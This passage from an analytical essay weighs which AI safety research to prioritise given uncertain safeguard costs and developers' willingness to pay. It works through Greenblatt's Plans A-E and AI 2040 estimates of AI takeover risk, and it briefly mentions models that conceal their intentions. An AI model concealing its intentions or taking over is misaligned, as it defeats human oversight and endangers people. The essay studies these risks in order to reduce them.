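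This model suits problems like fusion power, where a late solution is still useful. But a safeguard has to be ready before the dangerous system is, and there may not be enough time to do 10,000 times as much work. So the 50% would have to be replaced with the chance of success before that deadline, which could be far lower for the harder problem. Difficulty therefore matters more for AI safety than the logarithm suggests, especially if time is short.

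Researchers learn how hard a problem is as they work on it, but failure is hard to interpret. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who can keep working on an existing approach or spend resources developing a new one. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and the problem is either easy or hard. A failed attempt might mean that the approach is flawed or just that the problem is hard.

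Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all approaches are valid, and that a year's work on a valid one succeeds 80% of the time if the problem is easy and 20% if it is hard. A team has spent a year on one approach and failed. If the problem is easy, a new approach has a 40% chance of succeeding next year and the old one only 13%, so the team should switch. If the problem is hard, a new approach has a 10% chance and the old one 9%, so even a short delay from starting again makes the old approach the better choice.

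A team that first thinks the problem is easy will abandon approaches quickly. As failures accumulate, it should conclude that the problem is probably hard and return to some of the approaches it abandoned. Wu finds that the best strategy alternates between new and abandoned approaches, whereas someone who knew the difficulty from the start would never go back. By the same reasoning, a safeguard that researchers rejected as too costly may be worth reconsidering once they learn that the alternatives are costly too.

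### What else moves the peak?

The table assumes that research halves every cost, but an expensive safeguard may be easier to improve. Cotton-Barratt argues that progress in a field often depends on how many times the total work in it has doubled, because people make the easiest discoveries first. He also notes that the effects of independent breakthroughs tend to multiply, so two that would each halve a cost alone would together cut it to a quarter.

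Suppose each doubling of the work on a safeguard lowers its cost by 20%. Adding 990 researcher-years to a neglected safeguard that has had ten doubles the total more than six times, which divides the cost by about 4.4. Adding the same amount to one that has already had 1,000 doubles the total once and divides the cost by only 1.25. Now suppose the neglected safeguard probably costs ten times the budget and the well-studied one probably costs the same as the budget. The chance that the work makes each one affordable is:

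| Spread (*s*) | Well-studied, cost about equal to the budget | Neglected, cost about ten times the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 13% | 12% |
| 1 | 4% | 20% |

If the costs are known precisely, the two safeguards are almost equally promising. With a spread of 1, the neglected and much more expensive one is about five times as promising as the other. This reverses the usual advice, but only because people have done so little work on that safeguard. If a safeguard is expensive because researchers have spent years on it and run out of ideas, there is no reason to expect a large reduction in its cost.

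The peak also moves if developers' budgets for safeguards rise along with the cost. Visible danger can make developers accept higher costs, as the events of 2026 showed. If more dangerous systems need safeguards that cost ten times as much, but developers are alarmed enough to raise their budgets fivefold, the ratio of cost to budget only doubles. Research could then matter most in a scenario where safeguards now look prohibitively expensive. Dangers that stay hidden don't raise budgets in this way. A model that conceals its intentions may need much more expensive safeguards while giving its developer no new reason to pay for them.

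Differences in what is at stake can matter more than either of these effects. With a spread of 0.3, an expensive scenario would need about 36 times as much at stake as an intermediate one to be an equally good choice. With a spread of 1, it would need 1.4 times as much, and with a spread of 2, about 1.1 times. The same ratios apply to the scenarios' likelihoods. The less researchers know about costs, the more their choice should depend on how likely each scenario is and how much harm a safeguard would prevent in it.

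Timing is one reason to prioritise a scenario in which safeguards look expensive. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that people should favour work on risks that might come early, other things being equal, partly because they can expect more people to be working on these risks later. If dangerous AI arrives soon, researchers will have had less time to make safeguards cheaper and developers will have less time to apply them, so the cost ratio will probably be high. But fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, which makes each additional researcher more valuable.

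### The value of measuring costs early

If uncertainty about costs weakens the advice, reducing that uncertainty could be more useful than the first attempt to cut a cost. Suppose a team is considering ten safeguards that would each prevent the same amount of harm. Their costs are independent and could be anywhere from 0.01 to 100 times the budget, with every doubling equally likely. The team has two years and needs one year to halve the cost of a safeguard.

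If it picks two at random, the chance that it makes at least one affordable is 14%. If it spends the first year measuring all ten costs, it can look for one that costs between one and two times the budget. The chance of finding one is

1 − (1 − 0.075)¹⁰ ≈ 54%.

Measuring is almost four times as good, even though it takes half the team's time. With only two candidates, measuring would have no advantage, because the team could work on both.

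The measurements don't have to be exact. A safeguard that appears to cost 1.4 times the budget has a 38% chance of falling in the right range if the measurement error is about a factor of two, and a 12% chance if the error is a factor of ten. A quick prototype could therefore be enough to rule out most bad choices.

The results would also show whether a safeguard needs a cheaper design, someone to deploy it, or a plan for limiting it to a few dangerous tasks.

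Fraas and colleagues recommend that regulators decide when they adopt a rule what they will measure, how they will analyse it and what data they need, because the costs are often difficult to reconstruct afterwards. Harrington and colleagues consulted more than 50 experts and ended up with 25 rules. Several experts were sure that detailed evidence existed for particular rules, but the researchers couldn't find it.

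An AI company could avoid this by running the same tasks with and without a new safeguard and recording the compute, delays, staff time and lost performance. It would have to do so before switching the safeguard on everywhere, or it would have nothing to compare the results with. Companies may not want to publish the results if they would show rivals or legislators that a safeguard was a small burden. Harrington and colleagues note that regulators also have little incentive to check their old forecasts, since the answer may be embarrassing.

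Laws can also allow for costs that nobody has measured yet. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) recommends letting companies choose how to comply, which tends to lower costs and make rules more resilient to surprises. For example, Anthropic could still have switched to its cheaper classifier under a law requiring the robustness of its original classifier, but not under one requiring the original design. Legal Planet adds that regulations often include escape hatches in case costs are much higher than expected. A company could exaggerate its costs to use one, so escape hatches work better if someone outside the company can check those costs.

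Measurements also go out of date. If the safety tax peaks at a level of capability that no system has reached, today's measurements may be far below the cost at that level. Repeating the measurement on each new generation of models would at least show whether and how quickly the cost is rising. For example, if a safeguard adds 2% to running costs in one generation, 4% in the next and 8% in the one after, the cost is doubling each time. If that continues, a developer that will accept up to 20% can expect to pass its limit two generations later.

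## Which scenarios do researchers choose, and on what grounds?

Researchers have to choose projects before anyone has measured what every safeguard costs. Some have estimated how much companies and governments will give up for safety, and chosen their work accordingly. Greenblatt did this in October 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which he co-wrote with five others, gave new figures in July 2026.

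### Greenblatt's plans

Plan A gives safety work about ten years, Plan B one to three years, and Plan C two to nine months. Greenblatt describes two more plans for situations with less political will. Under Plan D, the company as a whole makes little effort, but a small team inside it, with limited compute, tries to get useful safety research out of the company's AI systems and prepares for handoff, when those systems take over building their successors. Under Plan E, almost nobody is working on the problem, so the main task is to create political will.

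He put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. After weighing how likely and how dangerous each plan was, he concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

*AI 2040* narrowed the gap in estimated risk between the plans. According to *The current bottleneck is political will*, a post by the head of the think tank CeSIA, Greenblatt's estimate of the risk under Plan A has risen to about 19%, while his estimate for Plan D is still about 45%. Moving from D to A would therefore remove 58% of the risk. His earlier figures implied an 84% reduction, which, according to the post, would require a nearly ideal Plan A.

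### A worked ranking

One way to rank scenarios is by

(probability of the scenario) × (risk in it) × (share of that risk a project removes).

*AI 2040* provides the first two. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports how likely five *AI 2040* authors think each plan is. It also gives estimates by one of them, Eli Lifland, of the chance of avoiding a takeover under each plan. The last column below is the middle of the authors' range multiplied by the takeover risk implied by Lifland's estimates.

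| Plan | What happens | Probability | Takeover risk | Probability × risk, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China slow down together and verify that both comply | 3–15% | 28% | 2.5 |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI programme and spends the time gained on safety | 8–15% | 50% | 5.8 |
| C+ | US regulation buys at least two months | 8–25% | 55% | 9.1 |
| C | The leading company gives up at least a month of its lead | 10–20% | 60% | 9.0 |
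| D | Companies race at nearly full speed and spend at least 1% of their resources on safety | 25–50% | 75% | 28.1 |

Lifland calls these figures rough guesses. Greenblatt is more optimistic, but his figures also put Plan D ahead. He gives Plan D a 28% chance of happening and a 45% risk of takeover, so it contributes 12.6 percentage points to the overall takeover risk. He thinks the risk under Plan C is about 20%, so even at the top of the authors' range for its probability, Plan C contributes only about four points.

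If a project removed the same share of the risk under every plan, work on Plan D would be worth about three times as much as work on Plan C and 11 times as much as work on Plan A. But the share a project removes depends heavily on what developers will accept, and it can differ between plans by a factor of hundreds. The middle probabilities in the table differ by a factor of about four, and the risks by a factor of less than three.

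The earlier model with a soft limit can show this. Suppose a safeguard removes a fifth of the takeover risk when developers use it, and research halves the delay it causes. Suppose also that developers' budget for delay is ten years under Plan A, two years under Plan B, four months under Plans C and C+, and two weeks under Plan D. The first three budgets are consistent with Greenblatt's figures, but the two weeks is a guess. The research then lowers the overall risk by the following number of percentage points:

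| Delay before research | Plan A | Plan B | Plans C and C+ | Plan D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1.69 |
| Six months | 0.00 | 0.05 | 1.20 | 0.11 |
| Three years | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

Each safeguard is most useful under a different plan, so a researcher who chooses a safeguard has more or less chosen a scenario too, whether or not they thought about it.

Across all the plans, the two-week safeguard is worth about 1.7 points, the six-month one 1.4 and the three-year one 0.5. This supports Greenblatt's preference for C and D over A and B, but gives little basis for choosing between C and D. To match the two-week safeguard, the six-month one would have to remove just over 25% of the risk instead of 20%, and the three-year one about 64%.

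The ranking also depends on the guess about Plan D. If racing companies would accept a delay of only two days, they wouldn't use the two-week safeguard. Research on it would then be worth less than 0.4 points, despite Plan D's high probability and high risk, and the six-month safeguard would come first.

### Do researchers assume too much political will?

Shlegeris has complained that AI safety researchers spend far too much time on scenarios in which developers will adopt very costly and inconvenient safeguards. One reason he gives is that employees don't want to risk making their companies look reckless by admitting how little delay the companies would tolerate. Another is that people outside the companies fear that openly discussing a future in which developers adopt only cheap measures would make it seem acceptable. They also hope that asking for a lot will make a smaller request look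 reasonable later. He thinks researchers have therefore paid too much attention to safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and other methods that aim for a high level of assurance.

These reasons explain why people might talk as if safety budgets were large. To show that researchers also choose the wrong projects, someone would have to count the projects and work out what budget each one needs.

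In the Redwood Research post on safety and usefulness, Shlegeris worries that thinking from a company's point of view biased him toward asking what people can do with little influence, and away from asking how to get companies to make major changes. He found this perspective healthy, because company staff often complain that safety researchers make impractical suggestions, but he now emphasises the second question more.

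*The current bottleneck is political will* also quotes him as saying that he used to think solving misalignment would take fundamental new insights. He now thinks about 40 known measures, none of which seems very hard, would probably deal with much of it, but he expects companies to have the time or appetite to carry out far fewer of them than he once did. The post also cites SaferAI's ratings of company safety, in which the best company scores 35% and a company that adopted every best practice already in use somewhere in the industry would score 59%.

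The post's main criticism of Greenblatt's framework is that it treats political will as fixed. In the ranking above, a researcher takes the probability of each plan as given and tries to lower the risk within it. An advocate tries to change the probabilities. On Lifland's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers the overall risk by

0.01 × (75 − 28) = 0.47 points.

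Advocates would have to shift almost four percentage points of probability to Plan A to match the 1.7 points from research on the two-week safeguard. That is a lot compared with the 3–15% the authors give Plan A now, but the 1.7 points is for a successful project with invented effects. The calculation doesn't show whether the shift or the successful project would be easier to achieve.

### Scenarios that choices can still affect

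*Senses of Alignment By Default* makes the general case for working on scenarios where effort can change the outcome, which it calls "affectable worlds". It sorts views about alignment into five groups. In the three most optimistic, advanced AI turns out safe because intelligence itself leads to good behaviour, because companies don't want to harm their customers, or because ordinary regulation and concern among staff are enough. In the most pessimistic, catastrophe is likely unless governments radically restrict AI development. In the fourth group, "tractable alignment", the usual incentives fail but a realistic amount of extra effort succeeds.

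The post's author gives this fourth view a little less than a 50% chance of being right but plans mainly for it, for much the same reasons that Anthropic expected research to matter most in its intermediate scenarios.

The conclusion that extra effort matters most in "tractable" scenarios follows partly from the definition, if "tractable" means that such effort is both necessary and sufficient. A researcher still has to find out whether a particular project would make a difference, and the category is too broad to help with that. It includes both a future in which transparency rules are enough and one in which companies need heavy penalties.

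Researchers can instead avoid relying on any one scenario. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* criticises plans that work only if a long list of conditions holds. It identifies eight such conditions in Google's April 2025 safety plan and says there are many more. For example, someone has to be able to tell which level of capability is dangerous, and Google has to devote enough of its compute to alignment research when the time comes. If each of the eight independently had a 90% chance of holding, the chance of all eight holding would be 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

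The post recommends using several measures that depend on different conditions. Google's plan partly fits this approach, since the company intends to train its models not to pursue harmful goals and to limit the damage if that fails. If three independent measures each have a 50% chance of being sufficient, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one will be. But if all three require a company to wait six months, an impatient company will use none of them. Protecting against this kind of failure requires safeguards with different costs, such as the three in the table above.

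A small team that tries to develop all three may finish none in time. Developing all three is therefore better advice for the field than for one researcher, who can look at what others are doing and fill a gap.

The plans also overlap more than a ranking suggests, and work on one scenario can be useful because it makes another more likely. Greenblatt thinks verification and openness about research, the main parts of Plan A, would provide much of its benefit even in a weaker form. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks attempting it could produce evidence that persuades world leaders to halt AI development altogether.

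### The danger of convenient assumptions

Yudkowsky's 2022 post on "death with dignity" attacked one version of this reasoning, in which someone whose plan will probably fail decides to act as if it will work, because everyone is doomed otherwise. He argued that this person has stopped thinking about the real world. People who do this also tend to make more than one such assumption. For example, a researcher might assume that alignment is fairly easy, that a careful company is in the lead and that governments will help. If each assumption independently has a 30% chance of being true, the research is for a future with a 2.7% chance of happening.

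A researcher can work on a scenario without believing it is likely. Suppose one project would lower the risk by five percentage points in a scenario with a 20% chance, and another would lower it by half a point in the remaining 80%. The first lowers the risk by one point on average and the second by 0.4, so the first is better, even though it will probably turn out to have been useless. If the researcher ignores these probabilities, the first project looks ten times as good as the second instead of two and a half times, and a third project that would help in both scenarios may look worse than it is.

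People who write such plans mostly separate what they recommend from what they expect. The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A, but all five authors who gave probabilities consider Plan D the most likely. Kokotajlo also recommends Plan A, although he told 80,000 Hours that he doesn't expect researchers to solve alignment in time. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, the advice for a careful company under Plan C comes with a similar warning that a takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows it.

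Readers find it harder to distinguish a plan's chance of success if attempted from the chance that it is both attempted and successful. Hamamoto's first article on *AI 2040* said the team gave it a 42% chance of success. He later corrected this, because 42% is Lifland's estimate of the chance of a great future if governments attempt Plan A. Multiplying it by a 9% chance that Plan A happens gives about a 4% chance of both.

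Some experts had similar trouble. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi quotes the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, who at first felt that too many unlikely things had to go right. He took this to mean the plan was unrealistic, when the obvious reading was that the problem is hard and this is the best plan available. Richard Ngo, who gave the authors feedback on drafts, objected that readers can't easily tell which parts of the story are goals and which are there for realism. Many others said the same to thezvi or each other, and one of the authors pointed readers to a supplement that separates the two.

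*Senses of Alignment By Default* nearly makes the same mistake. One sentence refers to people who agree that "we [should act as if we] inhabit" a tractable world. Without the bracketed words, it would describe people who believe that alignment is tractable, which the author considers slightly less likely than not. Writing down a probability seems to prevent this mistake better than good intentions do, because anyone can check whether the probability is still in the calculation.

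### Company staff, outside researchers and funders

People inside an AI company have the best information about its safety budget. They can see which safeguards their colleagues would tolerate, and Redwood Research points out that they can also check whether the company does what it agreed to. So they are well placed to work on measures for Plan D, such as ones a small team could introduce on its own.

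Employees can also try to move the company toward Plan C. *The current bottleneck is political will* suggests that they sign public statements, object on the record when the company weakens a safety pledge, or even resign publicly. It also suggests that they press chief executives, who can talk to heads of state directly, to speak more openly about the danger. These actions can reduce the influence employees need to get the company to adopt safeguards that take little money or effort. An employee whose work depends on colleagues' cooperation has more to lose by objecting than one who is about to leave anyway.

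Outside researchers know less about any one company's budget, but every company can use what they publish. The alignment roadmap shows why this matters. A leading company could prevent a catastrophe by giving its alignment method to its competitors, who will use it if it is cheap enough. If it remains expensive, those racing hardest won't use it, and the leader will have to stay ahead of them, get governments to restrain them or sabotage their work. A cheaper method can therefore let the leader avoid these much more dangerous strategies.

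*The current bottleneck is political will* proposes a shared library of safety techniques that any developer could install. More than a year after Anthropic published its research on classifiers, nobody had released a ready-to-use version, so each company had to build its own. Suppose ten companies would each need four months of staff time for this. If an outside team spent 12 months of staff time building a library that cut each company's work to one month, the total would fall from 40 months to 22. More importantly, the reduction for each company might be enough to let smaller developers, whose safety teams often have only a handful of people, adopt the classifiers.

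Some outsiders have skills that suit the less likely plans. Kokotajlo suggests that people who understand computer hardware work on devices to verify that a data centre isn't training new models, which Plan A would need. For people in policy, he recommends measures that governments could adopt sooner, such as protecting whistleblowers or limiting the share of compute that companies use for research. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. In that case, work on domestic regulation would be useful under C+ and could also lead to Plan A.

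A funder can pay for work on several plans at once and choose between research and advocacy. *The current bottleneck is political will* cites an estimate that US work on AI governance employs about 202 full-time researchers and 56 advocates. Its author would prefer equal numbers, or even three advocates for each researcher, and asks funders to stop rejecting groups because another group already talks to the same institution. The author declares an interest, since CeSIA does this kind of work, and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly.

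The post's evidence suggests that persuasion is slow. In one study, doorstep conversations of about ten minutes shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, so the author wants policymakers to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people. By the post's count, 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control over AI, up from a handful in early 2023. Advocates may have contributed, but AI systems also became much more capable over the same period. The author admits the effects of advocacy are mostly hard to trace, and suggests that funders pay for better tracking of political will. Safety researchers could use the same data to judge which costs developers are likely to accept.
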